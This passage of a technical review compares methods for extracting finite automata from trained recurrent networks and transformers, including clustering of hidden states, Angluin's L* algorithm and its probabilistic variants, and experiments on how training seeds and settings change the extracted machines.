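| mean shift, half the estimated bandwidth | 37 | 0.07 | 28% |
| mean shift, a quarter | 136 | 0.01 | 96% |
| mean shift, an eighth | 391 | 0.005 | 99% |

K-means with K = n, the number of target states, reached zero ambiguity in only 49 networks (4%), and even that may overstate how often it worked. K = n − 1 also reached zero ambiguity in 42 networks, which should be impossible with fewer clusters than states. The recorded strings probably missed some of the target states in those cases.

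Increasing the number of clusters from n to 8n raised the share of unambiguous clusterings to 58%. Average ambiguity at 8n was very low, but the worst network still had an ambiguity of 0.67, so using many clusters does not guarantee low ambiguity for any particular network. Muškardin and colleagues conclude that clustering alone is not reliable enough for safety-critical uses.

Mean shift did better than k-means and even logistic regression, partly because it produced many clusters from few vectors. To save time, Muškardin and colleagues ran it on only a quarter of the vectors, about 2,500 per network, and at the smallest bandwidth it produced up to about 1,500 clusters. Many of those clusters must have contained a single vector, which makes them trivially unambiguous.

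Having many clusters is not enough to eliminate ambiguity. OPTICS made more clusters on average than mean shift at a quarter of the bandwidth, but almost never reached zero ambiguity. DBSCAN's results suggest that a few very large, badly mixed clusters can keep ambiguity high even when most clusters are small and pure. At radius 0.5, its average ambiguity was only 0.002 when all clusters counted equally, but 0.18 when they were weighted by size. DBSCAN leaves vectors in sparse areas unassigned, and treating all of those as one cluster would produce this gap. OPTICS shows the same gap between its two averages.

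Ambiguity also varied with the type of network. It was lowest in GRUs and highest in Elman networks with ReLU units. Muškardin and colleagues suggest that the ReLU networks were more ambiguous because ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so the vectors do not collect near fixed values as they can with tanh. In 88% of the GRU experiments, two methods that learn flat boundaries both separated the states perfectly.

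This counts against the idea that GRU states are not spatially separable. A simpler explanation for the earlier failure may be that K was too small. Wang and colleagues stopped at K = 15. For language 5, which has four states, that is just under 4n, and even at 4n k-means was unambiguous for only 32% of Muškardin and colleagues' networks. The explanation fits language 6 less well, because its target machine has three states and K = 15 is already 5n.

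### Networks trained from constructed weights

A second experiment by Muškardin and colleagues helps explain why K needs to be so much larger than n. They set the weights of an Elman network by hand to reproduce a given DFA. Unlike a second-order network, a one-layer Elman network cannot represent every DFA with one hidden unit per state, so they used one unit for each transition, that is, each pair of a state and a symbol read in that state.

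The hidden vectors of such a network form one tight group per transition. For language 5, with four states and two symbols, this gives eight groups, two for each target state. Although the network is an exact finite machine, k-means with K = 4 has to join groups that may belong to different states. With K = 8 it can find all eight, and minimisation then merges them in pairs. Second-order networks can represent a DFA with one group per state, which may also be why they needed a smaller K in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

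Muškardin and colleagues then added random noise to the constructed weights, trained the networks again, and kept the 95 that reached 100% accuracy. Clustering these networks was much easier:

| Method and setting | Zero ambiguity, ordinary training | Zero ambiguity, constructed start |
|---|---|---|
| k-means, K = 6n | 47% | 95% |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.5 | 27% | 84% |
| mean shift, a quarter of the estimated bandwidth | 96% | 98% |

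Mean shift now needed only about 25 clusters on average instead of 136, so its success here was not trivial. That is close to the average of 30 transitions in the study's random DFAs, which suggests that training largely kept the constructed groups.

The experiment supports Muškardin and colleagues' conclusion that starting weights affect clustering, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The constructed networks were all of one type and size, learned only DFAs, and were kept only if they were perfectly accurate. Some of the ordinary networks were only 80% accurate, and accuracy is itself related to ambiguity.

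Muškardin and colleagues tracked the accuracy of networks and the ambiguity of their clusters during training. Ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations of −0.87 for Elman networks, −0.96 for LSTMs and −0.9 for GRUs, where −1 would mean that the two always moved in opposite directions. When a network stayed accurate on strings of 100 to 200 symbols, the ambiguity of its clusters on those strings stayed constant.

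Part of this correlation follows from the definition of ambiguity, which compares clusters with the target machine. A network that has not learned the target cannot have clusters that match it, however tight they are, so the correlation does not show that hidden vectors cluster more tightly as training goes on.

### What over-clustering and minimisation can repair

Minimisation can remove the extra states that extra clusters create, provided no cluster mixes states with different futures. Muškardin and colleagues extracted machines from several clusterings with zero ambiguity, including one with K = 4n for a network trained on language 5. All the machines had redundant states and could be minimised to the target machine. Over-clustering followed by minimisation can therefore remove differences caused by splitting one state into several, whether the split reflects the last symbol read, a few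 outliers or the researcher's choice of K.

Minimisation only merges states, so it cannot separate two states that were put in the same cluster. A larger K makes this less likely, but the cluster boundaries also have to fall in the right places. In the one-unit network with a threshold of 0.6, five equal bins gave the exact machine and six did not.

More clusters also leave less data for each transition. A machine with 1,500 states and two symbols needs 3,000 transitions. Each recorded vector supplies at most one observation of a transition, so 2,500 vectors would leave at least 500 transitions with no data. Others would have only one observation, so a majority vote couldn't correct an error in it.

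A wrong transition from a rarely visited state can cause many errors in some languages. Suppose an extracted parity machine has one faulty transition that leads to "even" when it should lead to "odd", and that the machine takes it at 1% of steps, independently of earlier steps. Each time, the machine's output flips and stays flipped until the next fault. The machine is then wrong on about 9% of strings of ten symbols and 43% of strings of 100 symbols.

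Clustering also cannot correct what the network has learned. If two training runs produced networks that learned different languages, finer clustering should make the difference between their machines clearer. Extracting the same machine at several values of K does not prove that the machine is right, because the one-unit network gave the same wrong machine with two bins and with four.

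## Extraction by asking the network questions

Query-based extraction tests whether the network accepts or rejects chosen strings, and adds a state only when some string requires it. Clustering methods have to divide the hidden space before anyone knows which divisions matter. Most query-based work uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an unknown regular language.

L* relies on answers to two kinds of query:

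- A membership query asks whether a given string is in the language. For a trained network, this only means running it on the string.
- An equivalence query asks whether a proposed DFA accepts exactly the right strings. If it doesn't, the answer must include a counterexample, a string that the DFA misclassifies.

Equivalence queries are the difficult part. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud note in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning* that no general procedure can decide whether a recurrent network and a DFA are equivalent, so extraction has to approximate the answer.

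### How L* builds a machine

L* stores the verdicts in an observation table. Each row stands for a prefix and each column for a continuation, and the entry records whether the network accepts the two joined together. The upper rows are candidate states. The lower rows extend each upper prefix by one symbol, to show where its transitions lead. L* proposes a DFA once the table meets two conditions:

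- The table is closed if every lower row has the same entries as some upper row. Otherwise, a transition would lead to a state that is missing from the upper rows.
- The table is consistent if two upper rows with the same entries still match after the same symbol is added to both prefixes. Otherwise, one state would need two different next states on that symbol.

For the language of only 1s, the table starts with the empty string as its only upper row and the empty continuation as its only column. The network accepts the empty string and 1 but rejects 0. The table is not closed because no upper row matches the row for 0. L* therefore moves 0 to the upper rows as a second state. The table is then closed and consistent, and the first machine L* proposes is the correct two-state one.

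Tomita's language 4 (strings without 000) takes more steps. The network accepts the empty string, 0 and 1, so the first table is closed and consistent, and L* builds a one-state machine that accepts everything. Suppose the equivalence query returns the counterexample 000. L* adds 0, 00 and 000 to the upper rows. The rows for the empty string and 00 now match, but adding a 0 to each gives 0, which the network accepts, and 000, which it rejects. L* fixes this inconsistency by adding the continuation 0 as a column. The rows for the empty string and 0 still match, but they have a similar inconsistency, so L* adds the column 00.

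| Prefix | followed by nothing | followed by 0 | followed by 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (upper) | accept | accept | accept |
| 0 (upper) | accept | accept | reject |
| 00 (upper) | accept | reject | reject |
| 000 (upper) | reject | reject | reject |
| 1, 01 and 001 (lower) | accept | accept | accept |
| 0000 and 0001 (lower) | reject | reject | reject |

The four different upper rows are the four states of the minimal DFA.

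*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) states that if all the answers fit one regular language, L* ends with that language's unique minimal DFA. The choice of counterexamples can't change this result, but it does affect the running time, which grows polynomially with the size of the minimal DFA and the total length of the counterexamples, according to *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025). If the network's language is regular, any variation between DFAs extracted from the same weights must therefore come from wrong answers to equivalence queries or from stopping early.

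Any two states of a DFA that L* proposes have different rows, so there is at least one continuation that the network accepts from one state and rejects from the other. Any DFA that matches the network must therefore have separate states for them. Zuurmond (2024), in *Probably Approximately Correct Automata Extraction from Neural Networks*, proves that a proposed DFA never has more states than the minimal DFA for the network's language. If an L* machine has more states than the target machine, the network has not learned the target language. Some of the LSTMs whose machines averaged 10.8 states instead of 5 must therefore have learned other languages, despite their near-perfect test scores.

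### Checking a proposal against the hidden vectors

Weiss and colleagues, who published their method in 2018 and an extended version in 2024, answer equivalence queries by comparing the proposed DFA with a rough machine built from the hidden vectors. At first, the whole hidden space is one region. A search explores the regions as Omlin and Giles did. It also follows the same symbols through the proposed DFA and pairs each region with the DFA state it reaches there. Two kinds of conflict can arise:

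- The network and the DFA give different verdicts on the current string. This string is a counterexample, and L* revises the DFA.
- Two strings lead to the same region but to different DFA states. Since the DFA is minimal, some continuation gets different verdicts from those two states. The search adds this continuation to both strings and runs the network on them. If the network and the DFA disagree on either, that string is a counterexample. If they agree on both, the region has mixed vectors with different futures, and the search splits it.

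Weiss and colleagues split a region by fitting a support vector machine, a classifier that here draws a curved boundary between the newest vector and the earlier ones. This adds one region, and the search starts again. If the search finishes without a conflict, the method accepts the DFA. Weiss and colleagues note that the accepted DFA may still not be equivalent to the network.

On its own, this search can end much too early, even on a perfect network for language 4. The first proposed DFA has one state and accepts every string. With a single region, the search runs the network on the empty string, 0 and 1, finds that the network accepts all three, and has no new region to explore. Because the DFA has only one state, there can be no conflict between states, and the search would accept the DFA without trying 000.

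### What can change the machine when the weights stay the same

Weiss and colleagues guard against early acceptance in two ways. For small languages, they test 100 extra random strings of up to ten symbols before accepting any DFA. When the alphabet is 0 and 1, about 24% of these strings contain 000. In their experiments, random strings supplied the first counterexample for languages 3, 4 and 7. For more complex languages, they instead give the method one accepted and one rejected string at the start.

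The first split is also much finer than the later ones. It cuts the whole space across each of the ten hidden dimensions in which the conflicting vectors differ most, which gives up to 1,024 regions. The researcher sets the number of dimensions, called the initial split depth.

With these safeguards, the method extracted the target machine from one GRU for each of the seven Tomita languages in under a second. All seven networks classified every test string correctly, though the first attempt at language 6 reached only 78% accuracy and Weiss and colleagues trained it again.

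Then they removed the random strings and reduced the split depth to one, using a larger set of networks. For LSTMs with 500 hidden units per layer and ten-state target machines, the average extracted machine shrank from 10 states to 1.7, and its agreement with the network fell from 100% to about 55%, although the weights did not change. They removed both safeguards together, so the experiment does not show which matters more. In the language 4 example, a deeper first split would not have helped, because no conflict triggers that split.

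The split depth also limits how much the partition adapts to the network. In a test on 40 poorly trained networks, the final partitions averaged 1,029 to 1,035 regions. The first split can account for 1,024 of these, leaving only about 5 to 11 from later conflicts.

The source of the counterexamples can matter as much as these settings. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU to predict the next symbol in strings of correctly nested brackets of three types, mixed with a few letters. They counted a string as accepted if the network gave every symbol, and the end of the string, a probability of at least 1%, and as rejected otherwise. They then ran L* on the same network for 400 seconds with each of three sources of counterexamples.

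| Source of counterexamples | What happened |
|---|---|
| Comparison with the hidden vectors | Mostly short strings that added one form of nesting at a time. The DFA grew to 26 states, then jumped to 47 when L* met irregularities in the network |
| Strings of up to 100 symbols, sampled from the network's predictions | The first counterexample had 57 symbols, and L* never reached a second proposal |
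| Strings of up to 10 symbols, sampled in the same way | L* proposed 23 DFAs, the last of which wrongly accepted three closing square brackets followed by a closing curly one |

The 57-symbol counterexample slowed L* because the table had to cover a much longer string. Weiss and colleagues suggest it may also have exposed many of the network's errors at once, forcing L* to build a large DFA from the start. The 1% acceptance threshold is also a choice, and changing it changes which strings are classified as accepted.

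When extraction does not finish, the resulting machine depends on the time limit. The 40 poorly trained networks, whose target machines had ten states and ten symbols, had an average test accuracy below 80%. For the LSTMs with 50 hidden units per layer, the average machine had 116 states after 50 seconds and 810 after 1,000 seconds, but its agreement with the network on strings of 1,000 symbols rose only from 85% to 90%. On a faster computer, the same time limit would presumably give a larger machine. L* spent most of the time filling in its table between proposals, while the average equivalence query took less than 1.5 seconds.

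Instead of L*'s last proposal, a researcher can return the rough machine built from the hidden vectors. For the same LSTMs, this machine stayed at about 160 states however long the extraction ran, and agreed with the network on only about two thirds of strings. Weiss and colleagues therefore return the last L* proposal.

### Replacing the search with random strings

Some methods answer equivalence queries with random strings alone, which requires no access to the hidden vectors. Angluin proposed this as the "probably approximately correct" variant of L*. The researcher chooses an error rate ε, a failure probability γ and a way of drawing strings. At the i-th equivalence query, the method tests

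rᵢ = (1/ε)(i ln 2 − ln γ)

strings, rounded up, and accepts the DFA if the network agrees on all of them. A DFA that disagrees with the network on more than a fraction ε of strings passes this test with probability at most (1 − ε) to the power rᵢ, which is at most γ/2ⁱ. Added over all queries, the chance of accepting such a DFA is at most γ. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) uses the same sample size for trees, so that the method works with any network that can classify them.

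The guarantee allows different runs to return different DFAs, as long as each is within the permitted error rate. Zuurmond tested this on one trained LSTM whose target language was strings with the digits 1 to 5 in order and letters scattered among them. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, the first query tests 369 strings and the tenth tests 993. Of 200 runs on the same weights, 119 (59.5%) returned the target machine. In an earlier run, the extracted machine returned to its start state after a misplaced digit instead of rejecting the string for good. This error affected 24 of 8,928 test strings, well within the permitted 1%.

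When Zuurmond reduced γ to 0.01, no run made this error. But the change adds only 161 strings to each query. If the error is as common among the sampled strings as among the test strings, the extra strings should prevent only about a third of the failures, so they alone do not explain why all the failures disappeared.

The settings can determine whether a language looks regular. Zuurmond also trained an LSTM on strings of a's followed by equally many b's, which no DFA can recognise. With the first settings, L* accepted a DFA after 31 equivalence queries. With ε = 0.0001 and γ = 0.01, it found no acceptable DFA within five minutes.

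How the method draws strings also matters, because the guarantee covers only the kind of string it samples. Weiss and colleagues tested a GRU and an LSTM trained on balanced parentheses mixed with letters, comparing random strings with their own search through the hidden vectors. Random strings rarely contain deep, correctly closed nesting. After 400 seconds, L* had reached a nesting depth of 2 for the GRU and 3 for the LSTM using random strings, and 8 for both using the search.

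A stronger search for counterexamples can reveal errors in an extracted machine that had a perfect score. In *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) extracted an eight-state machine that scored 100% in a competition. With stronger testing, they extracted a ten-state machine from the same network. L* never proposes more states than the network needs, so the network needs at least ten, and the eight-state machine must be wrong on some strings. From another network, they extracted an 18-state machine with an error rate of 0.0002%, but a stronger search found many counterexamples and the machine grew substantially.

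Other settings may make little difference when a network has learned its language well. Wickramasinghe and colleagues replaced the curved boundaries with flat ones, halfway between two conflicting vectors. They extracted machines from LSTMs starting once from a single region and once from a few k-means clusters. For each of the seven Tomita languages, both extractions produced machines with the same number of states, although the final number of regions often differed.

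### Perfect test scores and other languages

Extraction by queries often reveals errors that a test set misses. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Their method found that the network accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, which have no @ sign, and took less than four seconds to find each one. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds, and k-means with K up to 100 gave a machine that rejected every string.

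The GRU trained on balanced parentheses had a similar fault. It had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, but the search found an unbalanced string that it accepted. Until then, L* had produced DFAs that represented correct nesting to increasing depths. After this counterexample, it produced a more complicated DFA that no longer described balanced parentheses to any particular depth.

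A large machine can therefore accurately describe a network that learned something more complicated than its target. For the language of strings in which 0s and 1s alternate, Wickramasinghe and colleagues extracted the correct four-state machine from an LSTM and a six-state machine from a GRU that was 99% accurate. The six-state machine agreed with the GRU on 100% (rounded) of strings of up to 15 symbols. The two machines differ because the networks differ, and simplifying the larger one to four states would have hidden this.

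But a large machine may also be a poor description. L* separates states only on evidence that they differ, while its transitions are provisional. Each transition leads to the state whose row matches on the columns so far, and a later column may show that this is the wrong state. For the email network, L* proposed a 134-state machine after 178 seconds and then ran out of time on the next revision. The machine's accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, although the network classified them all correctly. Because its 134 states are all distinct, an exact machine for the network would need at least that many, but this one still lacks most of the network's behaviour.

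### Extraction from transformers

Adriaensen and Maene use the activations just before the output layer, because a transformer has no hidden vector that it updates from symbol to symbol. To get the vector for a longer string, they run the transformer on the whole string again. The rest of the method follows Weiss and colleagues, with a split depth of ten, all strings of length three as starting examples and a limit of 30 seconds. The table gives the results for three one-layer transformers per language, trained from different seeds and tested on strings of 100 symbols.

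| Language | Average correct length before the first error | Runs that gave the target machine |
|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | no errors | 3 of 3 |
| Position on a row of two squares | no errors | 3 of 3 |
| Position on a row of three squares | 77 | 3 of 3 |
| Brackets nested to depth 1 | 88 | 3 of 3 |
| Brackets nested to depth 2 | 45 | 3 of 3 |
| "First" (strings that begin with 1) | 59 | 2 of 3 |
| Parity | 17 | 2 of 3 |

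Machines from different seeds were thus identical for five of the seven languages. This is weaker evidence that the transformers agree than it seems, because extraction can miss their errors. On brackets nested to depth 2, the transformers made their first error after 45 symbols on average, yet every extracted machine matched the target machine, which makes no errors. The parity runs described earlier are a more extreme case.

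The training task helps explain this. Adriaensen and Maene trained these transformers to output the target machine's current state, so every state has its own label and L* can tell the states apart without testing continuations. If a transformer labels a few short strings correctly, the first closed table contains the whole target machine. The method returns that machine unless the search, which mainly examines short strings, finds a counterexample. All the successful extractions took 0.3 seconds or less.

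The other two runs, one for "First" and one for parity, reached the time limit and returned large machines that described their transformers only slightly better than the target machines would have. The remaining runs extracted the target itself, which cannot score better than itself, so any improvement in each task's average comes from the run that timed out. The improvement is about one more correct symbol for "First" and two and a half for parity.

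Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, first train a recurrent network to copy the transformer's classification and final internal representation of each string, then apply the method of Weiss and colleagues to the copy. Adriaensen and Maene object that the extracted states then correspond to regions of the copy's hidden space, not the transformer's, and that the copy is unnecessary.

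The copy also adds variation, because it has its own architecture and training run. Zhang and colleagues tried three types of copy for BERT, a widely used transformer design. The figures measure how often the extracted machine agreed with the transformer.

| Language | Elman-type copy | LSTM copy | GRU copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tomita 3 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Tomita 5 | 76% | 75% | 68% |
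| Tomita 7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues regard these differences as small. The type of copy made no difference for the languages that the transformer learned perfectly, but agreement varied by eight percentage points for language 5, which it had not learned. They report only one figure per combination, so their results cannot separate the effect of the copy's architecture from that of its training seed.

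In the parity experiment, the copy matched the transformer on only 50% of strings, but the machine extracted from the copy matched the transformer on 99.6%. The machine and the copy must therefore differ on about half of the strings, so the machine does not accurately describe the copy.

For two languages that the transformers had not learned perfectly, Tomita 3 and the binary multiples of three, the extracted machines had around 30 states. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers memorise specific sequences and miss the simpler rule. However, L* sent its membership queries to the copy, so the number of states shows how many prefixes the copy distinguishes. The extra states may have arisen when the copy was trained.

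## Experiments that repeat training from different seeds

The experiments described so far mostly changed how a machine is extracted from a trained network, whereas retraining from another seed changes the network itself. Dave and colleagues ran the main study of this effect, training each kind of network from ten seeds and extracting machines with both clustering and L*. They concluded that second-order networks give the most stable machines and, on weaker evidence, that clustering is more stable than L*.

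Dave and colleagues compared LSTMs, GRUs, second-order networks and multiplicative-integration networks on Tomita's seven languages and four Dyck languages (Dyck-2, Dyck-3, Dyck-6 and Dyck-8). A Dyck language consists of strings of correctly nested brackets, and the number in its name is the number of bracket types. The networks were small. Those trained on Tomita languages had 2 to 25 hidden units, which is one to five times the number of states in the target machine. The training strings had 2 to 50 symbols. They also trained a second set of networks on the Tomita languages and stopped training early.

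The study probably trained 3,600 networks, the number given in its abstract, although the methods text gives 3,200. Four network types, five sizes and ten seeds make 200 networks for each language and training method. Networks were trained in two ways on each of seven Tomita languages and in one way on each of four Dyck languages, which makes 18 sets of 200. The total in the appendix is 3,200 because it includes only two Dyck languages, but the results cover all four.

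### Seeds that fail to learn the language

On Tomita's language 6, the networks varied greatly in accuracy between seeds, even before extraction. Each network in this comparison had six hidden units, twice the number of states in the target machine.

| Network type | Standard deviation of accuracy over ten seeds, in percentage points | Seeds at 50% that would explain it, if the rest were at 100% |
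|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 0 | none |
| LSTM | 15.81 | 1 or 9 |
| GRU | 23.85 | 3 or 7 (which give 24.15) |
| Multiplicative-integration | 26.35 | 5 |

The last column is an inference, but the match is close. A network that always gives the same answer is right on about half of a balanced test set, so a score of 50% means that training failed. The figure for the multiplicative-integration networks has hardly any other explanation, because the sample standard deviation of ten scores between 50% and 100% can't exceed 26.35, and reaches it only when five scores are at each extreme. The LSTM figure could also come from a more even spread of scores.

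So the variation between seeds on language 6 seems to come mainly from some networks learning the language completely and others not learning it at all, rather than from all ten learning slightly different machines. Even perfect extraction could not remove this variation.

Ten seeds per network type is also a small sample. If second-order and multiplicative-integration networks were equally likely to fail, the five failures among the twenty would all be in multiplicative-integration networks only 1.6% of the time, so that difference is probably real. A single LSTM failure against none would be weak evidence of a difference. Even a type of network that fails a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of succeeding on all ten seeds.

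The small hidden layers may have favoured second-order networks. In Omlin and Giles's construction, a second-order network needs only one more unit than the DFA has states, so six units are more than enough for language 6. The other types of network may need more units, but they did not lack adjustable weights. An LSTM with three hidden units had 112, compared with 43 for a second-order network of the same size.

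### Machines with more than 200 states

On the Tomita languages, the machines extracted with L* and with clustering had similar average accuracy, and their accuracy varied about equally between seeds, but their sizes varied by different amounts. For language 5, whose target machine has four states, the largest L* machine had over 200 states for LSTMs, GRUs and second-order networks, and about 150 for multiplicative-integration networks. Clustering gave fewer than ten states for most seeds. The abstract attributes L* machines with more than 100 states to the partially trained networks, but in the main text the counts above 200 are among the results for ordinary training.

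Each of these is the largest machine from ten seeds, so each could come from a single unusual network. But L* never proposes more states than are needed to describe a network's behavior, so a network that yields more than four states cannot have learned the four-state language exactly. This happened with the second-order networks too, although they were the most stable on language 6.

The machines extracted by clustering are small partly because they can't have more states than there are clusters. If a researcher tries only small values of K, the number of clusters, the number of states will look stable even when the networks behave very differently.

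The number of states can also vary widely while accuracy hardly changes. *DeepDFA* (2024) reports results for machines extracted with L* from two-layer GRUs trained on noisy data from random 20-state DFAs. The machines' average scores were about 99%, with standard deviations of at most two percentage points, but they averaged 359 states with a standard deviation of 251.

### Networks stopped at 85% accuracy

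Dave and colleagues argue that an extraction method should also work on imperfect networks, since networks outside the laboratory are rarely perfect. They therefore stopped training the second set once validation accuracy passed 85%. None of these scored above 90%.

L* failed to extract a valid machine from LSTMs and GRUs on languages 3 and 7, and its results on languages 5 and 6 varied widely between seeds. K-means and self-organising maps gave more stable machines, especially from second-order networks. The most accurate machines were not always the most stable. On languages 3 and 7, the machines that clustering extracted from LSTMs had a higher average accuracy than those from second-order networks, but their accuracy also varied more.

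Errors in the half-trained networks, which L* would copy faithfully and clustering would smooth away, can explain only part of the difference between the two methods. A perfectly faithful machine has the same accuracy as its network, so ten such machines from networks that all score between 85% and 90% would have a standard deviation of at most 2.6 percentage points. If the accuracies of the L* machines varied much more than that, many of the machines did not match their networks. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own method, writing that L* tolerates noise poorly and that extraction becomes extremely slow and returns large machines on networks with complicated behaviour.

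The clustering machines have the opposite problem, because they can be more accurate than their networks. If a network is right on 87% of strings and its machine is right on all of them, the two disagree on 13%. Muškardin and colleagues found that low-ambiguity clusterings tend to need more clusters when a network is imperfect, so a very small machine from a half-trained network probably omits some of the network's behavior.

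Training can continue to affect extraction even after a network's accuracy has reached 100%. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) extracted machines from a network for language 6 after 2 and after 20 epochs, and the network classified every development string correctly both times. Their method builds a tree of prefixes, labels them with the network's classifications, and merges prefixes that have the same label and nearly parallel hidden vectors. The method needed far fewer strings to find the correct machine after 20 epochs than after 2. Networks trained from two seeds may likewise be at different stages of this process even if both have perfect accuracy.

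### Why no machine is exact for nested brackets

DFAs can recognise Tomita's languages but not Dyck languages. A string with three unclosed brackets needs three closing brackets to complete it, so a DFA must distinguish it from a string with four. It would need a separate state for each possible number of unclosed brackets, and no finite set of states is enough because that number has no limit.

Limiting string length makes the language finite, so a DFA can recognize it, but that DFA is huge. With two types of bracket, every sequence of up to 25 opening brackets needs its own state, because each can be completed within 50 symbols but requires different closing brackets. Including one rejecting state, the total is 2²⁶, so a DFA that is correct on all strings of up to 50 symbols needs at least 67 million states.

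Clustering consistently produced machines with fewer than 50 states. The table shows the deepest bracket nesting that a machine of that size can track exactly.

| Language | Greatest depth a machine with fewer than 50 states can track | States needed for that depth |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | 4 | 32 |
| Dyck-3 | 3 | 41 |
| Dyck-6 | 2 | 44 |
| Dyck-8 | 1 | 10 |

Every machine extracted for these languages is therefore an approximation. Two seeds can give different machines because their networks differ or because the extractions stopped at different points.

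GRUs and LSTMs learned the Dyck languages most easily and came close to 100% accuracy with fewer hidden units than second-order and multiplicative-integration networks. The accuracy of GRUs and LSTMs varied more between seeds on strings of 51 to 100 symbols than on shorter strings, whereas the accuracy of the other two types varied about equally on both.

GRUs were the most accurate networks, but clustering extracted the most accurate machines from second-order networks. Dave and colleagues interpret this as a sign that second-order networks learn the grammar while others memorise. Another explanation is that second-order networks behave more like finite machines, so a small DFA captures more of their behaviour. A GRU that tracks deeper nesting has learned more of the language, but a 50-state machine cannot represent the extra depth.

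L* varied most on these languages. The standard deviation of its machines' accuracy was often between 16 and 22 percentage points for GRUs and multiplicative-integration networks, compared with 5 to 15 for clustering. Many L* machines from LSTMs and GRUs scored below 50%. Where the network itself was close to 100%, its machine must have disagreed with it on about half of the strings, so the extraction had failed. Dave and colleagues observed that L* depended heavily on its initial counterexamples, which hurt it particularly on Dyck languages. Weiss and colleagues' experiments on balanced parentheses also showed that the source of the counterexamples determined the nesting depth L* reached.

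For second-order networks, both methods had standard deviations between 0.5 and 3 points, so L* was fairly stable there. It became unstable on networks whose behaviour was hard to capture in a finite machine.

The usefulness of accuracy figures for Dyck languages depends on the incorrect strings in the test set. For example, a ten-state machine for Dyck-8 can work without tracking nesting, rejecting only strings that end in an opening bracket or contain an opening bracket immediately followed by a closing bracket of the wrong type. This machine accepts every correct string and rejects more than 99.9% of random strings of 20 brackets. High accuracy on a test set whose incorrect strings are random would therefore be weak evidence that a machine or network had learned to match brackets at a distance.

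### Was the comparison with L* fair?

For each network, Dave and colleagues kept the best of five clustering machines, judged on validation data, while L* had one attempt.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a method finds the correct machine 70% of the time and otherwise returns one with 50% accuracy. With one attempt per network, the standard deviation of accuracy is about 23 percentage points. With the best of five independent attempts, failure is so rare that the standard deviation falls to about 2.5 points, although the method has not improved. Five clusterings of the same network are not independent, so clustering's real advantage was smaller, but it had that advantage throughout the study.

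The selection also used the correct answers, so it ranked a machine that matched the target language above one that matched the network. The final test scored machines the same way. Weiss and colleagues had instead kept the machine, among those extracted by clustering, that agreed best with the network.

Accuracy can be consistent across runs even when the extracted machines are wrong, as Merrill and Tsilivis's test of k-means shows. They trained one network per Tomita language and used five seeds to draw different strings for extraction. With K = 20, k-means found the correct machine for languages 1 to 6. On language 7, its accuracy was 57.35%, with a standard deviation of only 0.25 points, and the smallest of its machines had a single state. Their own method scored 99.62% on that language, with a larger standard deviation of 0.55 points, and found the correct machine in three of the five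 runs.

Earlier comparisons had favoured L*. Weiss and colleagues found clustering impractical on networks with 50 to 500 units per layer, where L* often succeeded, but the Tomita networks of Dave and colleagues had at most 25. Weiss and colleagues also found that machines extracted by quantisation were often more than 99% accurate on the test strings they covered. Clustering therefore seems able to describe such networks in principle, and its main difficulty in large ones is covering enough of the hidden space.

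The results support a narrower claim about clustering than the paper makes. When a network is imperfect and the aim is to recover a simple language behind its training data, clustering and then choosing among several machines gives more accurate and less variable results than one run of L*. The study doesn't show that clustering describes the networks more reliably. A test of that would need to give L* several attempts with different starting examples, select machines by the same rule for both methods, and score them on fidelity. It would also help to report how many different languages the ten minimised machines recognise.

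The finding about second-order networks has more support, since Wang and colleagues had already found that extraction from these networks stayed relatively stable across different initial hidden vectors, network sizes, training times and values of K. The ranking of the other types is less certain. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) reports that earlier work found it far harder to extract accurate machines from gated networks such as LSTMs, while Muškardin and colleagues found that GRUs had the clearest clusters of all. These results may be compatible, because Muškardin and colleagues discarded networks below 80% accuracy, whereas the spread that Dave and colleagues report for GRUs on language 6 includes the seeds that failed. Small GRUs may often fail to learn a language but cluster well when they succeed.

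### Later comparisons of seeds

No one seems to have published a replication of the extraction experiment as of late 2026. The closest follow-up, *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (Dave, Giles and colleagues, 2024), comes from the same group and examines networks without extracting machines from them. It compares LSTMs with second-order networks on Dyck languages and on languages that require counting, such as aⁿbⁿcⁿ, whose strings have equal numbers of a's, b's and c's. The networks were trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500.

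The follow-up varied how closely the rejected strings resembled the accepted ones. In the easiest set the rejected strings were random, in the middle set they were a limited number of edits from an accepted string, and in the hardest set they broke the rule only slightly, for example with one a too few and one b too many. In some networks, only the output layer was trained, and the recurrent layer kept its random starting weights. The table shows average accuracy on aⁿbⁿcⁿ over ten seeds, with standard deviations.

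| Rejected strings | LSTM | Second-order | LSTM with an untrained recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.28 ± 0.29 | 99.27 ± 0.48 | 93.14 ± 2.53 |
| A few edits away | 90.17 ± 15.30 | 97.27 ± 0.35 | 78.60 ± 1.54 |
| Near misses | 74.35 ± 13.23 | 82.10 ± 3.30 | 74.48 ± 0.73 |

When the rejected strings are random, both types of network look accurate and stable. On the harder sets, accuracy varies widely between LSTM seeds. On near misses, fully trained LSTMs did no better on average than LSTMs whose recurrent layer had never been trained. A seed comparison that uses only random rejected strings can therefore miss most of the variation.

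Dave and colleagues explain the LSTM results by how these networks count. An LSTM can add an amount ξ⁺ to its memory for each a and a negative amount ξ⁻ for each b, so after n of each the memory holds n(ξ⁺ + ξ⁻). This stays at zero only if the two amounts cancel exactly. If training produces 0.99 and −0.97, the memory holds 1 after 50 of each, about the same as after a single unmatched a. Slightly different values would fail at another length, which may be one reason seeds that agree on short strings differ on long ones.

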